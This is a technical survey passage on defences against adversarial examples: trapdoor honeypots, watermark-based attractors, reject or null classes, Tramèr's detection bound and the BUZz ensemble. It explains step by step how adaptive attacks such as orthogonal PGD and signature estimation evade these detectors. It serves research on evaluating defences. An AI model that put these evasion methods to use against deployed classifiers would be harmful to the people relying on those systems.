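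Both theorems show that images resembling the trapdoor succeed as attacks. Detection relies on the converse, that successful attacks resemble the trapdoor, which neither theorem supports. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that an attacker will always follow the trapdoor, and their evidence comes from running six existing attacks.

A counterexample shows that the gap matters. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, build a network from three parts: an ordinary classifier C, a part D that outputs the probability that the image contains a trigger, and a part W that identifies which label the trigger belongs to. The combined output is

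D(x) · W(x) + (1 − D(x)) · C(x)

This network meets the objective of trapdoor training, since it labels clean images as C would and outputs the planted label when a trigger is present. But D stays close to zero all around a clean image, so the gradient there is almost the same as C's, and an attack finds the same natural adversarial examples as before. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such a network, judging by the detection rates that Shan and colleagues report, but their training objective doesn't rule it out.

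### Detection rates and the cost on clean images

The designers tested the defence on four data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and YouTube Face. The six attacks included PGD, SPSA and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. The attacker had the trapdoored model's parameters but did not know about the defence. The table shows the results with every label defended and a 5% false positive rate. The last column is an estimate that counts rejections as errors and assumes that false alarms are equally common among correctly and wrongly labelled images.

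| Data set | Attacks detected | Original model, clean accuracy | Trapdoored model, no rejection | Trapdoored model, 5% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.1–100% | 99.2% | 98.6% | about 94% |
| GTSRB | 95.6–98.3% | 97.3% | 96.3% | about 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0–100% | 87.3% | 86.9% | about 83% |
| YouTube Face | 94.8–100% | 99.4% | 98.8% | about 94% |

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* describes the effect on normal classification as negligible, which is true of the trapdoors alone, but the detector lowers accuracy by several more percentage points. Reducing the detector's false positive rate to 2% would recover most of that loss while still catching at least 88.3% of the adversarial examples from each attack.

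The designers also tested some attackers who knew about trapdoors. One trained a substitute model on the outputs of a traffic-sign network with a single defended label. The substitute also learned the trapdoor, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks built on it. Another attacker removed the trapdoor by retraining and attacked the cleaned model. The detector missed most of the resulting images, but at most 6.7% of them fooled the trapdoored network. Even attacks built on the original model, before trapdoors were added, fooled the trapdoored network at most 3% of the time.

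These transfer rates look very low beside Sitawarin and colleagues' finding that their best transfer attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. This is probably partly because Shan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the trapdoored network gave the particular wrong label the attacker had chosen, whereas any wrong label lowers accuracy. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about attackers who only want the network to make some mistake.

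### Carlini's partial break

After a conference accepted the trapdoor paper, Nicholas Carlini of Google offered to test the defence, and its designers gave him their code. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reports that he took two and a half hours from first inspecting the code to the final break. He also published a recording of every keystroke.

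He measured the detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The designers had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 for existing attacks and 0.76 for their strongest adaptive attack, which could make changes more than six times as large.

Carlini began with the usual way of attacking a detector, which is to combine both aims in one formula. Among the altered images z within the budget, the attack looks for the one that maximises

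L(z, y) − λ · cos( g(z), S )

where L is the classification loss and S the trapdoor signature. The attack is rewarded for making the classifier wrong and penalised for resembling the trapdoor. Carlini found by trial that λ = 5 was too small and λ = 10 too large. With λ = 8, a hundred steps of gradient descent brought the AUC down to 0.46. The defence's designers had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why their attempt failed.

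A combined formula can give too much weight to one aim. If λ is too small, the attack keeps raising the loss of an image that the classifier already mislabels, and the detector still catches it. If λ is too large, the image evades the detector but keeps its correct label. At each step, Carlini's improved attack raises the classification loss if the classifier is still right, and otherwise lowers the image's similarity to the signature.

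Alternating in this way can be slow, because a step that helps with one aim often undoes progress on the other. To prevent this, Carlini removed from each classification step the part that would make the image more detectable. Let a be the gradient of the classification loss and d the gradient of the similarity. The attack moves along

a − ( (a · d) / ‖d‖² ) · d

which is at right angles to d. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, with a = (3, 1) and d = (1, 1). Moving along a would raise both the loss and the similarity. The formula subtracts (2, 2), leaving (1, −1), so the attack raises the first pixel value and lowers the second by the same amount. This still raises the loss, though more slowly, and for a small step the similarity doesn't change.

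The improved attack lowered the AUC to 0.02 at the original budget of 8/255. The detector caught none of the attacked images, even with a false positive rate of 10%. An AUC so far below 0.5 means the attacked images resembled the trapdoor less than clean images did. Also rejecting images with unusually low similarity would probably not help, because the attacker could stop once the similarity reached a typical value.

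Keeping the signature S secret doesn't save the defence. An attacker can estimate S by running an ordinary attack on many images and averaging the activations it produces. This works because the trapdoor draws ordinary attacks towards S, and the more reliably it does so, the more accurate the estimate. Carlini repeated the signature-based attack with this estimate in place of the true signature.

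### Several trapdoors and a random sample of neurons

Shan and colleagues changed the defence before the final version of their paper. They planted several trapdoors for each label, hoping to cover more of the ways the network can go wrong. They also had the detector compare only a random sample of neurons with the signature, and the defender can change the sample at any time. An attacker who has avoided the full signature may still match it on the neurons in the sample.

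Shan and colleagues tested both changes on MNIST against two attacks developed with Carlini, each of which could take 10,000 steps. One attack knew the signatures and the other estimated them, and both knew how many trapdoors each label had. When the detector used all the neurons, the attack that knew the signatures fooled the classifier and evaded the detector nearly 90% of the time. This fell to 40% when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. Additional trapdoors helped only slightly. Against the attack that estimated the signatures, combining additional trapdoors with the 5% sample brought the success rate below 40%, although Shan and colleagues note that a better estimate would probably help the attacker.

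The designers call these results preliminary and accept that both attacks effectively break the basic defence. Even the amended version let through a large share of attacks on one of the field's easiest data sets. Carlini did not analyse the amended version in his paper.

### Orthogonal projected gradient descent

A test on CIFAR-10 followed a year later in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), by Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, including Carlini. They turned Carlini's alternating attack into a general method for evading detectors. They use the term "perturbation waste" for budget that an attack spends on an aim it has already achieved while the other remains unmet. An attack that combines both aims in one formula needs the right λ to avoid this waste, and the right value may change during the search.

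The attack has two versions, both aimed at a wrong label chosen in advance. Selective PGD follows the classifier's gradient until the image gets that label, then follows the detector's gradient, and switches back if the label is lost. Orthogonal PGD chooses between the gradients in the same way, but also removes the part of each step that lies along the other gradient. Carlini had done this only for the classification steps. Orthogonal PGD also does it for the detection steps, so that evading the detector disturbs the label as little as possible.

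The team attacked the trapdoor designers' own trained models, converted to a different software library. They sent the adversarial images to the designers, who confirmed that the images evaded detection. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if the image got the chosen wrong label and passed the detector. The budget of 0.031 is the usual 8/255, and 0.01 is about a third of that.

| Attack on trapdoors, CIFAR-10 | ε | Success at 5% false positives | Success at 50% false positives |
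|---|---|---|---|
| Selective PGD | 0.01 | 99.8% | 50.5% |
| Orthogonal PGD | 0.01 | 100% | 93% |
| Selective PGD | 0.031 | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Orthogonal PGD | 0.031 | 100% | 92% |

For comparison, the defence's own evaluation had reported a 2% attack success rate at the smaller budget, according to Bryniarski and colleagues. The system in the right-hand column is impractical because it rejects half of all clean images, and orthogonal PGD still defeated it more than nine times in ten. The trapdoor worked against a simple attack. When the team took a single gradient step that ignored the detector, the classifier's accuracy fell to 6%, but the detector's AUC was 0.994.

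The defence Bryniarski and colleagues describe includes random sampling of neurons, so sampling did not protect it on CIFAR-10, probably because a random sample carries much the same information as the full set. Shan and colleagues had found that about 900 neurons, drawn at random from almost any layers of their traffic-sign network, made a signature that caught more than 96% of attacks. If almost any sample works for the defender, an attacker who moves away from the full signature will usually move away from the sampled one too. Bryniarski and colleagues don't mention planting several trapdoors per label. Combining these with sampling may work somewhat better, but on MNIST the additional trapdoors contributed little.

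Bryniarski and colleagues also used the method on three published detectors that plant no weakness, and every attack succeeded at the larger budget and a 5% false positive rate. If a detector computes a smooth score, an attacker who has its parameters can follow the gradient of that score as well as the classifier's. With a trapdoor, an attacker may also be able to estimate the score without those parameters.

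### Trapdoor words in text classifiers

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, adapted trapdoors to text to defend against universal triggers. A universal trigger is a fixed phrase of a few words that makes a classifier give the wrong label to almost any text it is added to. DARCY searches the vocabulary for trapdoor words, trains the classifier to give the planted label when they appear, and trains a second network to detect their effect on the classifier's output. Against attackers who didn't know about the trapdoors, detection AUC was 99% in most cases, with fewer than 1% false positives on average and almost no loss of performance on clean text. An attacker who built an imitation of the detector could reduce detection almost to zero when each label had one trapdoor, but with ten or more the detector still caught over 98% of attacks. When the attacker had access to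 the real detector, detection fell sharply regardless of the number of trapdoors, and Le and colleagues conclude that such access is the key to attacking defences of this kind.

### Attractors made from a watermark decoder

Zhang, Chang and Lee's objection to trapdoors was that training an image pattern into a network does not control the gradient. Their own defence controls it directly. They define an attractor as a point x₀ in the space of images such that, from anywhere in its neighbourhood, the gradient that the attack follows points towards x₀:

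cos( ∇ₓ L(x, t), x₀ − x ) ≥ 1 − μ

Here L is whatever quantity the attack uses and μ is small. A trapdoor is one change that works on nearly every image, whereas attractors are separate points scattered throughout the space. Zhang and colleagues argue that attractors are therefore harder to discover by averaging over many attacks, the method Carlini used to estimate the trapdoor signature.

They obtain the attractors from digital watermarking, which hides a message in an image by slightly changing its pixels. A watermark decoder, W, measures how strongly each of a fixed set of messages is present. The designers choose as many messages as there are classes, pair each class with a message, and add the decoder's outputs to those of the protected classifier C:

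M(x) = ( C(x) + W(x) ) / | C(x) + W(x) |

The division only rescales the outputs. An attacker who raises M's score for "dog" now also tends to strengthen the message paired with that label, and one who lowers the score for "cat" weakens the message paired with "cat".

One of their decoders divides the pixel scale into steps. With a step of 64, the values 32 and 160 stand for the bit 0, while 96 and 224 stand for the bit 1. A pixel value of 100 is 4 away from the nearest value for 1 and 60 away from the nearest value for 0, so it counts strongly as a 1. They used steps of 3 and 128 together. With a step of 3, the values for each bit recur every 6 units, so every pixel is within 3 of a value for either bit, except at the extreme ends of the scale. At this step size, every image has an attractor for every class within the usual budget of 8. The step of 128 is meant for attacks that average the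 gradient over several points or iterations, since averaging tends to smooth out the fine pattern.

Adding a second output doesn't spoil the classifier, because the decoder's outputs are small. But they change rapidly as the image changes, which gives them large gradients. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier C had much larger outputs than the decoder W, but W had much larger gradients, so C mostly determines the class and W mostly determines the attack's direction.

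The detector looks only at W(x) and rejects an image if any of these conditions holds:

- The largest output is above a threshold U, which suggests that an attacker has pushed the image towards a chosen label.
- The smallest output is below a threshold L, which suggests that an attacker has pushed it away from its true label.
- The standard deviation of the outputs is above a threshold σ₀, which suggests a search of some kind.

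The system can also try to recover the original label. It returns the class with the weakest watermark if the attack seems to have pushed the image away from its true label, or C's own prediction if the attack seems to have aimed at a particular label.

### How far the designers tested attractors

Zhang and colleagues ran 18 existing attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was 90.1% accurate by itself and 89.6% accurate with attractors, detection and recovery, at a false positive rate of 0.5%. The table shows how often attacks got past the whole defence on CIFAR-10 in several settings. The DeepFool attack looks for a short route across the class boundary.

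| Setting, CIFAR-10 | PGD | DeepFool | Most successful of the 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker ignores the detector | 0.0% | 1.9% | 18.1% |
| Attacker sees the recovered label | 6.3% | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| Decoder merged into the classifier | 2.3% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Transfer attack on the merged model | 59.0% | 25.3% | 73.9% |
| Same, with an adversarially trained network as a check | 13.2% | 10.3% | 20.1% |

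In the first of these settings, the defence relies almost entirely on the detector. PGD still changed the label of 94.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the detector caught every one. Under the same conditions, three older detectors let through 78.5% to 98.5% of DeepFool's attacks. Those comparisons use attackers who ignore the detector, and trapdoors had also done well against such attackers.

The simple sum of C and W has the same weakness as the luring network, since an attacker with the parameters can remove W and attack C directly. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a single network in which both tasks share every layer except the last, then added the two last layers together so that no separate decoder remains. The table's third row shows the drawback of this merging. They say a further threshold would stop DeepFool in this setting, but suspect that someone could find a way round the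 merging.

They also designed some attacks of their own. Averaging PGD's gradient over several steps and over nearby images raised its success on CIFAR-10 to 24.3% against the simple sum and 46.2% against the merged network, at a 0.5% false positive rate. A query attack that used only the returned class, with up to 40,000 queries per image, got past the detector 5.3% of the time. When they gave this attack the outcome of detection and recovery, it always found an image that the system accepted and mislabelled, but the average size of the change rose from 0.102 to 0.251.

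The transfer attacks in the table are more damaging. The attacker trained a substitute on a different collection of similar photographs and never used the protected model's gradient. PGD images made this way fooled an undefended classifier 62.9% of the time and the merged network 59.0% of the time, so the attractors made little difference. As with luring, an attacker who works from another model never encounters the decoy. The check with an adversarially trained network makes these attacks succeed considerably less often, by rejecting any image on which it disagrees with the merged network. How much the attractors add to that result is unclear, because the designers don't report the check's performance without them.

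None of these tests is equivalent to the attack that broke trapdoors. An attacker who had the parameters of the simple sum could use C's gradient to change the label while keeping W's outputs at values typical of clean images. Orthogonal PGD would need little modification, because the detector's three conditions are simple functions of W's outputs. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no attack designed for their method, and Bryniarski and colleagues did not include it among their four cases. Attractors have not been broken as trapdoors were, at least partly because they have not been tested against an equivalent attack.

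*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) proposes another use for attractors. A seller plants different attractors in each buyer's copy of a model, so that a buyer who attacks their own copy is led to images that don't fool the other copies. But if the buyer attacks a separately trained model instead, they may well find an adversarial example that works on every copy.

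## Training a reject class to fill the space between classes

A reject class lengthens the distance an attack must cover, whereas trapdoors and attractors change its direction. The defender adds an extra class to the network's outputs and trains the network to assign it images that belong to none of the real classes, hoping that it will occupy the space between them. An attack that pushes a picture of a 4 towards the 9s should then reach the reject class first, and the system would return the null label ⊥.

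### Why an ordinary classifier leaves no gaps

An ordinary classifier always picks the class with the highest score, so it cannot decline to answer. *Using null samples to shape decision spaces and defend against adversarial attacks*, published in Towards Data Science, gives the example of a network trained on the ten digits, which will label a picture of a donkey as a digit. The network's ten classes fill the whole space of possible images, although real digits occupy only a tiny part of it, and the boundary between two classes can run very close to real images of either.

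*Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* (Roos, 2020) demonstrates this with three-pixel images, so the whole space can be drawn as a cube. Each image contains either a "down ramp", two neighbouring pixels with brightness 2/3 and 1/3, or an "up ramp" with the two values reversed. The ramp occupies either the left or right pair of pixels, and Roos added noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel. Real images therefore come from four small boxes, which together fill at most 0.4% of the cube. A small network trained only on ramps divided the entire cube between "down" and "up", and many parts of the "up" region lay close to real down ramps.

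Roos then replaced half of the training images with random noise labelled "null". The two ramp regions shrank to fit closely around the boxes, and the null class filled the rest of the space. An attacker who wants a down ramp accepted as an up ramp now has to make it very similar to a real up ramp, by changing two pixels by about 0.3 each.

Random noise can cover a three-dimensional cube, but no training set can cover the space of possible MNIST images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values, which allows more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images. A defender therefore has to choose a few images to represent everything that is not a digit, and the main versions of the defence differ mostly in this choice.

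### What the designers put in the extra class

For MNIST, Roos used three kinds of null image:

- Uniform noise, in which every pixel has a random value.
- Mixed digits, each the average of two pictures of different digits.
- Shuffled digits, made by cutting a picture into square tiles and rearranging them.

Mixed digits lie halfway between two classes, where a buffer is most needed. Shuffled digits keep the strokes and textures of real digits but not their shapes, so the network can't accept an image just because it contains pen strokes. Half of the training images were null.

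*Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* describes a similar design, in which the extra class is trained on interpolated images and on natural images that belong to none of the task's classes. McCoyd and Wagner (2018) added a single large, diverse class of background images to the training set, intended to fill the space around the class boundaries. Mendolia (2023), in *Reducing Adversarial Failures in Neural Networks*, also trained models with a "None of the Above" class.

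None of these designers needed to know anything about attacks. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used the attacks themselves. They had found that a statistical test could usually tell a batch of 50 adversarial examples from a batch of ordinary images, and inferred that a network could learn the difference too. Their outlier class takes these steps:

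1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Run attacks on it to make an adversarial example from each training image.
3. Label all of these examples "outlier", whatever digit they came from.
4. Train a new network on batches that contain two-thirds original images and one-third outliers.

The defender makes the outliers once, using a network that they then discard. The new network has different boundaries and therefore different adversarial examples, which may lie where there are no outliers.

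*Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes NULL labelling, which avoids this problem by generating new adversarial examples from the current network throughout training. Real images vary a little from the training set, so a network that rejected every small deviation would reject many of them. NULL labelling therefore makes the target probability of the NULL class depend on how much of the image has changed.

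To set this probability, they attack a separate set of images and count how many pixels each attack needs. If changing 5% of the pixels is enough to fool the network on 60% of the images, an image with 5% of its pixels changed gets a NULL probability of 0.6. With p for that probability, K for the number of real classes and q for the confidence that the network should have in a clean image, the target probabilities are

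NULL: p
true class: q · (1 − p)
each other class: (1 − q) · (1 − p) / (K − 1)

On MNIST, K is 10 and q is 0.9. For an altered 4 with p = 0.6, the network learns to give 0.6 to NULL, 0.36 to "4" and about 0.004 to each of the other digits. A lightly altered 4 has a small p and should keep its label, while a heavily altered one should be rejected. In both cases the network learns to give very little probability to the wrong digits.

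### The designers' results

The table compares the three designs that their authors tested on MNIST. It lists accuracy first for ordinary networks, then for networks with the extra class.

| Extra class | Attack | Outcome on MNIST | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULL label (Hosseini and colleagues) | Transfer from a substitute trained on 100 images | No attack succeeded | 99.35%, then 99.46% |
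| Outlier class (Grosse and colleagues) | One gradient step on the defended network | At least 99.78% detected | 99.2%, then 98.0–98.8% |
| Outlier class (Grosse and colleagues) | Saliency-map attack on the defended network | 83.76% detected, 16.22% succeeded | 99.2%, then 98.0–98.8% |
| Null class (Roos) | One gradient step on an ordinary network | Almost none succeeded with mixed and shuffled digits | 99.23%, then about 99% |

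At each step, the saliency-map attack alters the few pixels that do most to change the label. McCoyd and Wagner tested their background class on EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters as well as digits. The background class helped detect simple attacks but not advanced ones.

Clean accuracy falls only slightly in every row, much less than it does with trapdoor detection or with comparing two networks in the luring defence. The attacks are also weak. Hosseini and colleagues gave their attacker 100 labelled digits to train the substitute and 50 more to check it, and they note that more data would have raised the success rate. Roos's attacker took only one gradient step, on a different network, and made no use of the defended one.

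Roos's results for large perturbations are weak evidence of robustness because the attack was weak. Networks trained on both mixed and shuffled digits made almost no misclassifications at any budget up to ε = 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. But at ε = 1 the attacker can change every pixel to any value, and so can replace a picture of a 3 with a real picture of an 8. A network that labels 99% of clean digits correctly will almost always classify it as an 8. The attack failed at this budget only because a single gradient step doesn't produce a real 8.

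Mixed digits may also suit MNIST unusually well. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so Roos describes the images as lying near the corners of a 784-dimensional cube. A gradient step moves an image along a face of the cube towards another corner, and the averages of two digits mostly lie on those faces. Photographs have many intermediate pixel values, so they don't lie near the corners. Roos did not test the method on photographs or against PGD, and says both tests are still needed. The null class also rejected nearly every image altered by more than 0.1, including many that people could read easily.

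Performance on harder data was less consistent. For German traffic signs, NULL labelling lowered clean accuracy from 97.77% to 97.37%. Transfer attacks that changed a few pixels almost never succeeded, and those that made small changes to every pixel succeeded less than 10% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues found that the errors came from moderate changes, which were large enough to make the network lose the right label but too small for it to choose NULL. Grosse and colleagues' outlier class gave almost no protection to a classifier that detects malicious Android apps. A one-step attack still succeeded against 92.2% of apps, about as often as it did without the outlier class.

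How well their outlier class detected attacks also depended on which attack supplied its training examples. A network trained on saliency-map examples detected 96.6% of one-step attacks at ε = 0.275, but one trained on one-step examples detected only 9.63% of saliency-map attacks, and the other 90.37% fooled it. An extra class trained on one attack can evidently leave most of the space around a digit uncovered, even on MNIST.

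### Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers, including the outlier class. They tried attackers who didn't know about the detector, attackers who knew only the method, and attackers who had every parameter.

They used the Carlini–Wagner attack. For an original image x and a chosen wrong label t, it looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

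‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the straight-line distance between the images, which adds up the changes to all the pixels, and c balances closeness against success. With Zᵢ for the network's raw score for class i, the other term is

ℓ(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ for i ≠ t, minus Zₜ ; −κ )

This falls as the score for t catches up with its strongest rival, and stops falling once t leads by κ.

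A reject class needs no special treatment in this formula, because it is just another class that isn't t. Suppose the attacker wants a 4 accepted as a 9, and the network currently scores the altered image 6 for "4", 5 for "9" and 8 for "outlier". The highest-scoring class other than "9" is "outlier", which leads by 3, so the attack changes the image to lower that score relative to "9". If "4" becomes the highest again, the attack lowers that score instead. It stops only at an image that the network accepts as a 9. The attacker can therefore use the outlier score to move the image out of the buffer, as with the trapdoor detector.

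Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Grosse and colleagues' defence and trained its outlier class on examples from a stronger attack. The class detected 98.5% of new examples from an attacker who didn't know about it, but an attacker with the network's parameters succeeded on every image. The average distance from an image to its adversarial example rose about 10%, from 2.05 for the undefended network to 2.26. On CIFAR-10 the increase was less than 5%. The class also failed there against the attacker who didn't know about it, since detecting 70% of the attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images.

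Hiding the parameters did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner gave half of the MNIST training images to the defender and half to the attacker. The attacker trained a copy of the defence, including the outlier class, and transferred adversarial examples from it. These succeeded 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3. Without the defence, the same procedure had the same success rate at a distance of 5.1. Changes of that size are probably visible in a picture of a digit, but the outlier class increased the average distance by only 4%.

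This reverses a finding of Grosse and colleagues, who tried a similar transfer attack and reported that about 6.7% of the images fooled the network, even though their attacker had the defender's own training data. The main difference was that they used the saliency-map attack, while Carlini and Wagner used an optimiser. Grosse and colleagues later added a footnote acknowledging that optimisation-based attacks defeat their method, but noting that these attacks take more computation.

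Carlini and Wagner also defeated the other nine detectors. Two used a separate network to recognise adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner combined each of these with the classifier into a single function with an extra class, then ran the same attack. They judged detectors made from additional networks or layers the least effective. The best of the ten made random changes inside the network and checked whether the label stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, it forced attackers to make changes to the images about five times as large, but people still could not see them.

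A detector that analysed the overall pattern of pixel values seemed to work well on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner found that it was relying on the image border, which is nearly always black in real digits and slightly lighter in attacked ones. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the detector could not tell clean and attacked ones apart. Any reject class trained on MNIST could learn the same shortcut, so Carlini and Wagner recommend testing on other datasets as well.

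The papers that proposed NULL labelling and Roos's null class did not test them against a comparable attack. Hosseini and colleagues did let the attacker query the defended network and train a substitute with its own NULL class, but they found that this helped little because the network labelled most of the queries NULL. They did not try an attack that used the network's own parameters, or a substitute trained on a large data set. NULL labelling may resist such attacks somewhat better than the outlier class, since its adversarial examples are updated as the network trains. However, those examples all come from one method that changes a limited number of pixels, and the outlier class had failed on attacks of a kind it was not trained on.

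There is no comparable reason for optimism about Roos's null class, because its training images don't depend on the network's weaknesses and the training procedure doesn't search for gaps in the buffer. An attacker who has the network's parameters could run the existing Carlini–Wagner attack on it by choosing a target digit.

### How much rejection can gain

These failures don't rule out a better reject class, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that the gain is limited, whatever the method of rejection. Tramèr compares two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. The first is an ordinary classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at a budget of 4/255, and the second can reject inputs and has a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 8/255. He proves that the second defence implies the first, even though it sounds more modest. The first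 would have been an obvious breakthrough, since the best result without additional training data was then about 79%.

A model with a reject option is robust at a clean input x, with true label y, if it labels x correctly and returns either y or ⊥ (reject) for every input within ε of x. Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure, so a model that rejects everything is not robust.

From this model, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. It receives an input z, which an attacker may have altered, and works as follows:

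1. Run the original model on z. If the model returns a class, return that class.
2. If the model rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the model accepts.
3. Return the label of any accepted input found. If there is none, return a random class.

The claim is that this classifier gives the right answer whenever the original model is robust at x and the attacker has moved the input by at most ε/2. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, the rule that a path through a third point is never shorter than the direct path.

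- If the model accepts z, its label must be y, because z is within ε/2 of x and therefore within ε.
- If the model rejects z, the search has something to find. The clean input x lies within ε/2 of z, since that is as far as the attacker moved it, and the model accepts x. The classifier doesn't know which point is x, but it doesn't need to.
- Whatever accepted point w the search finds, its label is also y. The distance from x to z is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from z to w, so w is within ε of x. The model returns only y or ⊥ there, and it did not return ⊥.

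The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where the original model was robust at ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high, because it returns the same label whenever the original accepts a clean input. Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, with class A to the right of 0, class B to the left and a reject band from −0.4 to 0.4, the model is robust at the input 0.45 for ε = 0.85. The construction should give a classifier that withstands moves of 0.425. Suppose the attacker moves the input left by that amount, to 0.025, where the model rejects it. The search covers −0.4 to 0.45, where the only accepted points lie just above 0.4 and all have the label A.

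If the attacker goes a little further, to 0.01, the search covers −0.415 to 0.435, which includes accepted points of both classes, so the classifier may return B. But an ordinary classifier with its boundary at 0 already withstood any move of less than 0.45. The reject band nearly doubled the distance to an accepted error, but it did not make the two classes easier to tell apart.

Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a defender can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it. If this detector accepted an attacked input with the wrong label, every point within ε/2 of that input would have the same wrong label. This would include the point halfway back to the clean input, which the classifier must label correctly if it is robust at ε/2. However, the detector also rejects clean inputs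 near a boundary, so its clean accuracy may be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds, and their results closely match this factor of two. Tramèr cites a certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and a certified detector with 37% at 8/255. When each budget is doubled, the classifier reaches 33% and the detector 32%.

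### The cost of the search

No one could run the constructed classifier as described. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 8/255, the search has to cover changes of up to 4 in each colour value. Most of an image's 3,072 colour values could then be any of nine whole numbers, which gives more than 10²⁹⁰⁰ images to check. The defender could use gradient descent to look for an accepted image, much as an attacker looks for a misclassified one, but this might miss every accepted image.

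A sceptic could therefore reply that a robust detector may be feasible even if a fast robust classifier isn't. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to turn unlimited computation into robustness. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and he cites evidence that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does far worse on new ones. He also points out that the constructed classifier uses its unlimited computation only after training, when it classifies inputs.

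As Tramèr acknowledges, this part of the argument is a judgement about current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues have since raised robust accuracy considerably, but they did it by training with much more data as well as more computation. Their result doesn't show that a long search at answering time would help an existing model.

### Checking a claimed detection rate

The theorem gives a quick way to judge whether a detector's reported results are plausible. The reader converts them to a robust accuracy at ε and compares it with the best known classifier at ε/2. If a paper reports only error rates, Tramèr uses the lower bound

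robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarms + missed attacks + classification errors)

One CIFAR-10 detector, by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), had up to 20% false alarms, 19% missed attacks and 5% classification errors when attackers could change an image by a straight-line distance of up to 4. That leaves at least 56% of inputs handled correctly. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was only 10% accurate under attack at a distance of 2, so either the detector implied an enormous advance in classification or its designers had not found the strongest attack. On MNIST, they had allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could simply submit the other picture.

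Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the reported results of 12 implied a classifier far better than the best available. One of the 12 was Grosse and colleagues' outlier class, whose results imply at least 98% robust accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5, while the best classifier had 94% at ε = 0.25. Carlini and Wagner had already broken the outlier class, but this comparison alone would have been reason to doubt it. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which Tramèr considers the main reason for the inflated figures.

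The best classifiers have improved since then, so comparisons today need newer figures. The leaderboard record is about 75% at 8/255, so a claim of 85% at 16/255 for a CIFAR-10 detector would imply a clear advance over every classifier listed there.

A detector can pass the check and still fail completely, so a plausible claim still has to be tested with an adaptive attack. On CIFAR-10, the trapdoor designers reported 5% false alarms, at most 6% missed attacks and 13.1% classification errors, which gives a robust accuracy of about 76%. If their budget was the usual 8/255, this compares with Tramèr's 79% at 4/255, and the claim looks reasonable. Yet Orthogonal PGD evaded the detector on every image at the same false alarm rate.

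The theorem covers every method of rejection, including disagreement between several networks, but it counts every input within the budget, whether or not an attacker could find it. A defender who keeps the parameters secret may therefore do better than the limit against attackers who must work from a substitute model. The absence of successful transfer attacks on Hosseini and colleagues' MNIST network is consistent with the theorem, but it does not show that the network would resist attackers who have the parameters.

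## Rejecting inputs on which several networks disagree: the BUZz defence

A defender can also create a buffer region without training a reject class, by running several networks and rejecting any input on which they disagree. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues proposed such a defence, BUZz, in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (2019) and revised it in 2020. BUZz uses two, four or eight networks, each given its own altered version of the image. It returns a class only if every network chooses that class. Otherwise it returns the null label ⊥, so seven votes for "dog" and one for "cat" lead to a rejection.

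BUZz has no decoy network, unlike the luring defence, which can also reject images on which its two networks disagree. BUZz relies on secrecy instead. Its designers assume that attackers never obtain any network's parameters and that the system shows only its final answer, without scores or individual votes.

### How disagreement creates a buffer

In the earlier example with inputs on a line, class A lies to the right and class B to the left. Suppose one network puts the boundary at 0.2 and another puts it at −0.2. Both label an input at 0.45 as A. An attacker who can move the input by at most 0.5 can reach −0.05, where the first network labels it B but the second still labels it A, so the system returns ⊥. To get the label B, the attacker has to move the input more than 0.65, past −0.2. The buffer is the gap between the two boundaries, and it has the usual drawback that the system also rejects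 clean inputs there.

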